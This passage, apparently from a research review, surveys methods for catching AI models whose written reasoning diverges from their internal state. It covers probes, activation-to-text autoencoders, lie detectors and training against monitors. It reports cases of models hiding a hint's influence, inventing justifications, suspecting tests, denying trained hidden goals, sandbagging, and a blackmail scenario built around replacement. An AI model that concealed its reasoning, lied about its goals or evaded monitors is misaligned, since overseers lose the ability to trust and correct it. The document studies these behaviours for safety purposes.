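The later text does not seem to be all for show, because phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" are less common in confident responses than in doubtful ones. Boppana and colleagues used the text monitor to mark every step that showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. They counted a response as confident if the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that, and compared these responses with all the others. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the confident responses had 0.020 such turns per step and the others had 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

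A change of course in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. In one response about Python, the probe favoured the answer that was right for an older version of the language, then switched when the text reached the difference between versions. But the abstract's claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's output is too strong for a difference of about two to one. Within a ten-step window, reconsiderations also followed these shifts for only some combinations of model and dataset, and the pattern changed with the size of the window.

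Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, are more sceptical of phrases that signal hedging or rechecking. They made three smaller models give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning and recorded the confidence in that answer, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. In GPT-OSS 20B, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Hedging and rechecking were frequent after the boundary but rarely changed the answer.

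They also altered numbers in the reasoning about competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. Answers were more likely to stay the same when only the later numbers changed, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary. Even so, changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so the later text has some effect on the answer.

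### What an alarm on the lag would flag

A monitor that flagged responses whenever the activations had settled on an answer but the text had not would flag mostly easy questions. The probe on DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses, so the monitor would flag up to 41% of them. Nothing in these results suggests that the flagged answers are more likely to be wrong. The probe is more useful for saving computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

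Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the lag more than difficulty did. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. An operator who set the same threshold for both would get very different alarm rates. Scalena and colleagues probably disagree with *Reasoning Theater* partly because they chose different questions. They discarded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions on which *Reasoning Theater* found the reasoning most performative.

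Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined individual reasoning steps in nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step they converted the activations into token probabilities, as if the model were about to answer, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors found, the text continued although the answer's probability had stopped changing.

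This method locates idle text better than reading does. Three language models given only the text mostly reported that the model had settled too early, and did not identify the later steps as idle. When Li, Yang and colleagues replaced these steps with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

The method would perform badly as a fault alarm. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of questions on a planning benchmark correctly, even though the two readings agreed on only 33% of steps. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, which a running monitor doesn't have. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, agreement was about 90% for four models and 25% or less for the other five. A split this sharp may reflect how the models format their answers more than how they reason.

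Li, Yang and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning raised accuracy more, which complicates the link with easy questions. The correlation was −0.42, though the planning benchmark accounts for much of it. A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still keep writing long after reaching it.

### Thinking text against answer text

Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and a short answer for the user. A monitor can compare the two without access to activations, so the method works wherever the developer exposes the thinking text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts for 12 open-weight models. Each of 498 questions came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, a leaked answer key or a tag in the question's metadata. In 10,506 responses the model gave the wrong answer that the hint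 suggested. Young searched both texts for words that would reveal the hint's influence, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Thinking text | Answer text | Responses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Omits it | Mentions the hint | 48 | 0.5% |
| Omits it | Omits it | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An earlier study of the same data, *Lie to Me* (2026), found a similar gap, with the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of answers. The newer breakdown shows that when only one of the two texts mentions the hint, it is almost always the thinking text. A monitor that flags any difference between the texts would catch 55.9% of the influenced responses. In another 32.4%, the user can see the hint's influence in the answer. In the remaining 11.8%, both texts omit the hint, so the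 monitor would not flag them, as with any shared error. Finding those cases would take evidence from outside the two texts, such as the activations or a second run without the hint.

The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking text varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS 120B never mentioned the hint in an answer. The share also varied by type of hint, at 72.2% for hints about the model's own earlier answer and 38.7% for a professor's opinion, which models usually acknowledged openly.

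Much of the gap is innocent, because in the models with the largest gaps, most of these answers were a single letter, which leaves no room to mention anything. But some answers gave an invented reason. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text supported one option, but its answer defended the hinted option with a mechanism that wasn't in the thinking text. Operators should care much more about such cases than about single-letter answers, but a keyword search can't distinguish the two.

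The search can also match words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" in a long text about science where they don't refer to any hint, which would inflate the count for thinking texts. It would miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable". Some of the wrong answers may be unrelated to the hint, since a model can choose the suggested option by its own mistake.

Young did not measure false alarms, because the study covers only the responses, out of about 35,000, that matched the hint. A model may write in its thinking text that the professor is mistaken, reject the hint, and give the right answer without mentioning the hint. As before, the thinking text would mention the hint and the answer would not, so the monitor would flag a model that had behaved well.

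### Following a probe through the reasoning

A monitor that also reads the activations could in principle catch some cases where both texts look clean. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict from the request and the reasoning whether the reply would be harmful. The reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

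They evaluated the probe at every token, which produces a trajectory of scores. Reading each token on its own gave an erratic signal that moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. They therefore let the probe keep the highest value so far in each of its internal dimensions:

zₜ = max( z₁, …, zₜ ).

A final layer turns zₜ into a score, which can still rise or fall. On one test set, probes that pooled the tokens in this way had an average AUROC of 0.925, versus 0.72 for probes that used only the last token. As in *Reasoning Theater*, the relevant information was spread across the text, and many individual tokens did not contain it.

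The pooled probes also did better than three language models that judged the reasoning text. When trained on the tested models' own responses, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97, while the judges reached at most 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model under test. The probes had the advantage of also covering the user's request and learning from labelled examples.

A second classifier then used the shape of the trajectory, including its trend, its volatility and the level it settled at. This helped most on unfamiliar data. The trajectory added 21.7 points on average in the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, but added little where the probe already worked well. For most of the models, the benefit also carried over poorly between two sets of mathematics problems.

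The results are much weaker when the reasoning and the reply conflict. At a 5% false alarm rate, the ordinary probe and the trajectory each caught only about 40% of these cases. If 3% of 10,000 responses were of this kind, the monitor would catch 120 of the 300 and raise 485 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be real.

A probe on a model's reasoning may also add little to what the text already shows. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model reread its own analyses of security flaws. Probes detected whether an analysis contained a given step, such as tracing the flow of data, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers trained on the text alone did about as well. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers was no larger when the model reread its own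 analysis than when it read another model's. A fair test of probe trajectories would therefore compare them with a trained text classifier as well as with language models that judge the text without training for the task.

### Harmless and harmful omissions

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating written reasoning as an account of how a model works. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, with a higher share in medical AI. On this view, when a hint changes the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, this shows that the reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on it as an explanation.

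Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the text may be incomplete without being false, because a short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They sampled many responses to the same hinted question and measured how often at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this rate approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, taking more samples hardly raised the rate for the small models.

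Repeated sampling helps someone studying the model more than it helps a runtime monitor. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples will mention it 81% of the time, but a monitor that checks only one response will still miss the hint 90% of the time.

Their second argument is more interesting. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, and c and c_h the reasoning that each produces. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

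p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

This compares two runs without the hint that differ only in the reasoning text. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the difference was clearly above zero in all the small models, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the text contributed to the answer and didn't just justify it afterwards. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a related possibility, that a hint acts as a slight bias which accumulates through the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. An operator may find this more worrying than reassuring, because every sentence can look reasonable while the whole text leans towards the hinted answer. The evidence is also noisy, since the language model used to detect mentions of the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged and found only 31% of the real mentions.

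The strongest case for reading a model's written reasoning comes from tasks the model cannot do without it. In an online discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic's 2025 study of hints, one commenter pointed out that the unmentioned reasoning was simple enough to happen without any writing. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by using clues that the model had to work out, such as a sum or a puzzle. It examined 21,272 responses in which the clue required written reasoning and found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of solving it.

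METR also built a detector that read the problem and the response but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial. The task may have been unusually easy for the detector. The problems were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was a sign that something was missing.

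Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the comparison on 11 newer models. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The share of responses that did so without mentioning the hint exceeded the chance level by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required computation, this excess nearly disappeared for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always said so. It's unclear from the experiment whether the other models couldn't decode the hints, or could decode them but followed them less often once they had to reason about them in writing.

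The harm an omission does depends on how the omitted factor affected the answer. A model that keeps reviewing options after its answer has settled wastes time but rarely misleads anyone about the result. If it instead follows a leaked answer key and then gives a medical reason for its choice, the user gets a wrong answer and can't see where it came from, even if the influence took no reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence about long computations than about simple influences, so a second channel is most useful for simple influences.

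Written reasoning may not stay informative, even for long computations. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their work on a hint even when they could have decoded it without writing. Because the task didn't require them to write it out, training against a monitor could stop them from doing so. Experiments with hints also don't cover everything a model may leave unwritten, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

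## When a model believes something it does not say

A test can be unreliable if the model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Before releasing a model, developers place it in simulated situations where it could do harm and count how often it does. If the model behaves well because it recognises the simulation, the count is poor evidence of how it would treat real users. Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal raises a similar problem, because a false denial can read exactly like a true one. In both cases a monitor has to compare the model's text with its beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

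### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that somebody chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no such question. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

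L = E ‖ h − R(z) ‖², with z sampled from V(h),

where h is the activation vector, V is the verbaliser, z is its description and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

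This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers now train both copies on ordinary summaries first and penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point.

A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the vector, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the description can still be wrong about what the vector does. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "bored" for every suspicious state and "suspicious" for every bored one. The reconstructor could learn the swap and reproduce both vectors perfectly. Starting from ordinary summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score can't rule it out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still treat this score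 as their main test of whether a description is faithful.

### How often Claude suspected a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

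To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model flagged the transcript if it judged that at least one description showed awareness of a test. This grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A separate grader looked for the same awareness in the model's own text.

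Seven of the 16 evaluations tested alignment and nine tested capability. On ten of them, the activations showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the text never mentioned a test. The text mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. The Claude Code figure in the table below also comes from the paper, and the other percentages come from Anthropic's own summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

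| Setting | Share flagged from activations | Awareness in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% | None |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% | 5% or less |
| Blackmail test | Lower than in the text | More than 5% |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% | 5% or less |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) | 5% or less |

Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so they were probably false alarms.

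The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. A 0.6% chance would produce the 26% on SWE-bench. A result of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare settings.

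The SWE-bench figure may also partly measure familiarity with the task format. One of the descriptions counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a kind of problem from its training data without concluding that somebody is testing it.

In the blackmail test, the descriptions also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. A sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the sentence in which the model mentions a test, but even the tokens next to that sentence produced descriptions with no sign that the model suspected one. A monitor that relies on the descriptions should therefore treat a lack of suspicion in them as only weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

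### Checking a belief nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no ground truth to check the measure against, so they changed conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure moved as expected. The comparison between evaluations and real use was one such check. They also computed a vector from the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

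These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something about testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A verbaliser that only measured how much a text resembled a test would also give high values for evaluations and lower ones for the rewritten prompts. The added vector came from prompts about testing, so it could have made the descriptions mention testing without changing what the model believed.

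Other findings were easier to confirm. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces which internal features influence an output led to the same conclusion. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. Its descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

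The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the description for a couplet about a man and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no such way to check a claim about what the model suspects.

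Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward for verifiable true ones in a short final phase of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward does not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge cannot verify them.

They also had Qwen3-8B look up facts with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations referred to "mock license records" or fake audit results. About 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts were wrongly counted as signs of fabrication. Detection varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method, but the test shows that the descriptions can expose a deception that the model conceals in its text.

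The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading 50 positions in a transcript takes about 25,000 tokens. That is practical for an audit before release but not for checking every request.

### Did the suspicion change the behaviour?

Even if the descriptions are right and the model did suspect a test, a developer needs to know whether it would have behaved worse without that suspicion. Later work suggests that the descriptions rarely answer such questions.

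*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (Sood) examined two small public versions of the method. A model answered survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a user's stated preference. A classifier trained on the words of the descriptions predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with 0.992. It predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with only 0.601, no better than the 0.616 achieved using the answer alone.

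The activations sometimes contained information that the descriptions left out. When the prompt claimed that most people had chosen a certain option, the descriptions predicted whether the answer had changed with an AUROC of 0.577, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.859. The training objective may explain the omission. Sood added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had changed the answer, and the reconstructor did no better when the sentence was true than when it was false, so training apparently did not reward the verbaliser for including this information.

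Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with misleading hints. They compared wrong answers caused by a hint with wrong answers that Qwen3-8B would have given anyway. After an early gain, the method got no better at telling the two apart, even with longer training or improved versions. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Sood's probe is some evidence against that, although it may have detected the model's uncertainty rather than the effect of the pressure.

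Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a much wider range of behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An AI agent had to predict, from a transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to a natural language autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard this as evidence against the autoencoder's usefulness in harder cases, such as determining whether an unspoken suspicion of a test drove a model's behaviour.

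The method did better at finding a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that automated auditors found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it. Karvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the contrast arises because an implanted motive appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is similarly unrelated to the conversation, so it would be easy to notice, but noticing it would not reveal its effect.

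Changing a model's activations tests for a cause more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description of its activations to include a penalty for even numbers, used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not recur on the public version of the service. But the same approach could show whether removing a model's suspicion changes what it does in a safety test.

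### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for something narrower than a free description of the model's state. They want to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This leaves out misleading statements that are true, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. It does require a rule for deciding what a model believes. They say that a model believes a statement in a given context if it meets at least one of three criteria:

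- Contextual evidence: the context clearly establishes the statement, as when a tool reports that a payment failed.
- Neutral elicitation: the model makes the statement with high probability once the researchers remove a pressure that leads it to state the opposite.
- Training-instilled belief: the model does well on training data that it could fit only by internalising the statement.

A model's knowing falsehood is contextual if the belief it contradicts rests on evidence in the context. For example, if a tool reports that a payment failed and the model tells the user it went through, anyone with the transcript can label the statement a falsehood. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, because labelling them requires knowing more about the model than the transcript shows. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for instance, the transcript doesn't show whether it has one.

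The criteria are workable, but each replaces belief with something easier to establish. Neutral elicitation assumes that the answer a model gives when it isn't under pressure is sincere. The training criterion assumes that the model couldn't have learned the right responses as a reflex.

In one experiment using neutral elicitation, the researchers kept general-knowledge questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key marked some option as correct. If the model switched to a different letter and defended it, its claim that it would have given the same answer without the key counted as a lie. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe separated lies from honest claims almost perfectly. This is consistent with the poor results on influence above, because the task was easier. In the honest cases the key agreed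 with the model's belief, so a probe only had to detect that an answer was one the model would normally reject, whereas Bazzani and Mossing compared wrong answers with other wrong answers.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, because these are easy to label in large numbers. Most of their 163,016 transcripts include a follow-up question about whether an earlier answer was accurate, and a reply that is either true or false. The probe in the main experiment is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last question and reply.

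To score a denial, they remove the model's written reasoning and append the question "Did you respond truthfully?". They then run the model with each of the two possible replies already filled in and compute

c = s("Yes") − s("No"),

where s is the probe's score for a falsehood. If the denial was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so c should be high. If the denial was honest, c should be low. The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

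To create a case where they knew the model was lying, they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, whenever an enterprise customer asked about graphics processors. The model did so on 158 of 159 new questions and denied having this goal in all 92 interrogations. They compared its denials with those of another fine-tuned model that did not have the goal and whose denials were therefore honest. The probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold they used, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

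A monitor that reads only the text can't tell a model that falsely denies having a goal from one that truthfully denies it if their transcripts are identical. It gives both transcripts the same score, so over many such pairs its detection rate equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5, however capable the monitor is. In practice the wording may vary a little, but a difference in style would show at most which model wrote the denial, not which model had the goal. The activations can differ even when the text doesn't, because the two models have different weights.

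That raises the possibility that fine-tuning had increased all of the Bird Labs model's scores, whether or not it was lying. But the probe also separated this model's lies about Bird Labs from its honest denials of goals it lacked (AUROC 0.997), which is evidence against this explanation.

The researchers had also trained the model to behave normally when the last line of the system prompt marked the user as a free-tier customer. It never recommended Bird Labs to those users, so the researchers treat its denials there as true. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 2% of these, compared with 94% of the denials to enterprise customers. The AUROC for the free-tier denials was still 0.745, so they tended to score higher than the same model's denials of other goals. Either the topic of Bird Labs alone raises the score or some trace of the goal remains active.

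The experiment also depends on removing the model's written reasoning. In nearly every enterprise conversation, the model wrote down its goal before denying it, and the researchers kept only the lies where it had done so. The result therefore shows that the probe can work without the written reasoning, but not that it would detect a goal the model never writes down.

### Results for other hidden goals

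Bird Labs was the easiest of eight cases. The other seven models came from an earlier study at the UK AI Security Institute. In the table, self-report is the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
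| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
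| Fails maths questions in English on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe and the self-report were equally good on average, though they did well on different models. As with the earlier logic problems, an operator should therefore check the model's output before using a probe, since the self-report requires only a follow-up question.

### The earlier negative result

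In *Did you lie?*, the study that supplied the seven models, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had reached a discouraging conclusion. They trained detectors on models instructed to lie, then tested the detectors on models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
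| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The collapse came partly from setting thresholds on ordinary conversations, since the probe on the answer still had an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

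Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven kinds of model, compared with 0.75 for the better of the earlier probes. Single-layer linear probes trained on their larger collection reached 0.74 to 0.86, so reading more layers and tokens explains much of the improvement. But in this comparison their probe read transcripts that still included the reasoning, where the model had stated its goal. With the reasoning removed and a different set of honest answers, its AUROC on the seven ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 (see the table above).

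The newer results make it likely that models trained to lie leave some signal in their activations. But a probe that misses 60% of the lies in the median case falls well short of what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope, a detector reliable enough to support a confident claim about what a particular model believes.

### Why the truth is hard to establish

The labels can be uncertain even for a model built for the test, such as the one that fails maths questions on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that their probe missed this model's lies because the model doesn't firmly believe, in that context, that it has the goal. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, also caught only 6% of the lies. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier maths question that the model had answered wrongly on purpose.

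Another possible explanation is that the wrong answer puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. The oracle and the probe could also fail on the same cases. If researchers take a missed lie as evidence that the model had no belief to lie about, they can no longer count the probe's errors.

Cooney and colleagues argue that training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee a lie, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may learn the sentence as a reflex. They tested for beliefs by looking for their effects on other tasks. One model had learned that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender, it used the feminine form.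 Across such tasks, their two generations of gender models relied on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of cases. An older model trained to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. They also surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, which makes good or bad results from those models hard to interpret.

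The testing is also circular, because researchers can only prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says by detecting the lie some other way. Every verified test model's belief therefore shows up somewhere, whether in its reasoning or in a translation. Researchers could not include a model that concealed a belief everywhere, although that is the model a developer would most want to detect.

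The criteria are harder to apply to a model that nobody built to lie. Researchers didn't implant the belief, so they can't infer it from the training data, and they may not know which pressure to remove to get a sincere answer. The closest natural example in *Telling FIBS* is a set of 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But a Claude model supplied the labels, and the researchers left out the 81% to 92% of answers that it rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. The labels also record whether an answer is false, not whether the model believes it is false.

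A model may also hold a belief in only some contexts. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model from a free account would get a denial that the probe correctly classifies as honest, even though the same model promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers.

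## What training does to the disagreement

Most of the monitors discussed so far were used on models that had not been trained against them. A developer with a working monitor has an obvious reason to train the model against it, since penalising whatever triggers the monitor should teach the model to avoid the fault. But the model may learn only to avoid triggering the monitor, and still have the fault.

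A conflict between two channels can disappear in three ways. Repair removes the fault, so both channels are right and therefore agree. Suppression removes the disagreement but leaves the fault. In accidental loss, training for another purpose weakens the signal that the monitor reads, even though nobody penalised the alarm.

The alarm rate can't distinguish these cases. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of answers that set off the alarm is

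A = w · d + (1 − w) · f.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 12.5% of all answers. If training reduces wrong answers to 1%, the monitor flags 5.75% of all answers. If training leaves the wrong answers unchanged but the monitor now flags only 12.5% of them, it also flags 5.75% of all answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the first training outcome leaves 100 wrong ones, while the second leaves 1,000, of which the monitor misses 875.

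A steady alarm rate is no more reassuring, because a monitor that flags 12.5% of answers at random has the same alarm rate as the working monitor had before training.

### Training the detector and the model together

The best evidence of repair comes from *RAGognizer*, which attaches a small detector to the middle layer of a model that answers from retrieved documents. For each token, the detector estimates the probability that the documents don't support it. Training adjusts the detector and a set of added weights in the model together, to minimise

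L = L_text + λ · L_detect,

where L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, L_detect is the detector's error on labelled tokens, and λ is 1. The second term penalises wrong verdicts and does not penalise alarms. The model therefore gains nothing from making an unsupported token look supported, because the detector would then be wrong.

The questions were about facts from Wikipedia with sources dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the original test models to have learned. Half the questions came with the relevant passage, and the rest came only with similar but irrelevant passages, so the model should have declined to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the hallucinated tokens, and its labels mostly matched those of one human annotator on a sample of 100 responses.

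| | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, joint training | Llama-2-7B, text training only | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| With the relevant passage | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Without it | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Questions declined | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

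Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers mostly made Llama-2 decline to answer more often, and it hallucinated more when the passage was provided. Joint training brought the share of declined questions close to the ideal 50%. It also strengthened the internal signal, raising the AUROC for separating hallucinated tokens from supported ones in Llama-2's middle layer from 0.79 to 0.90. Fewer faults and a clearer signal are what one would expect from repair, whereas suppression would have weakened the signal.

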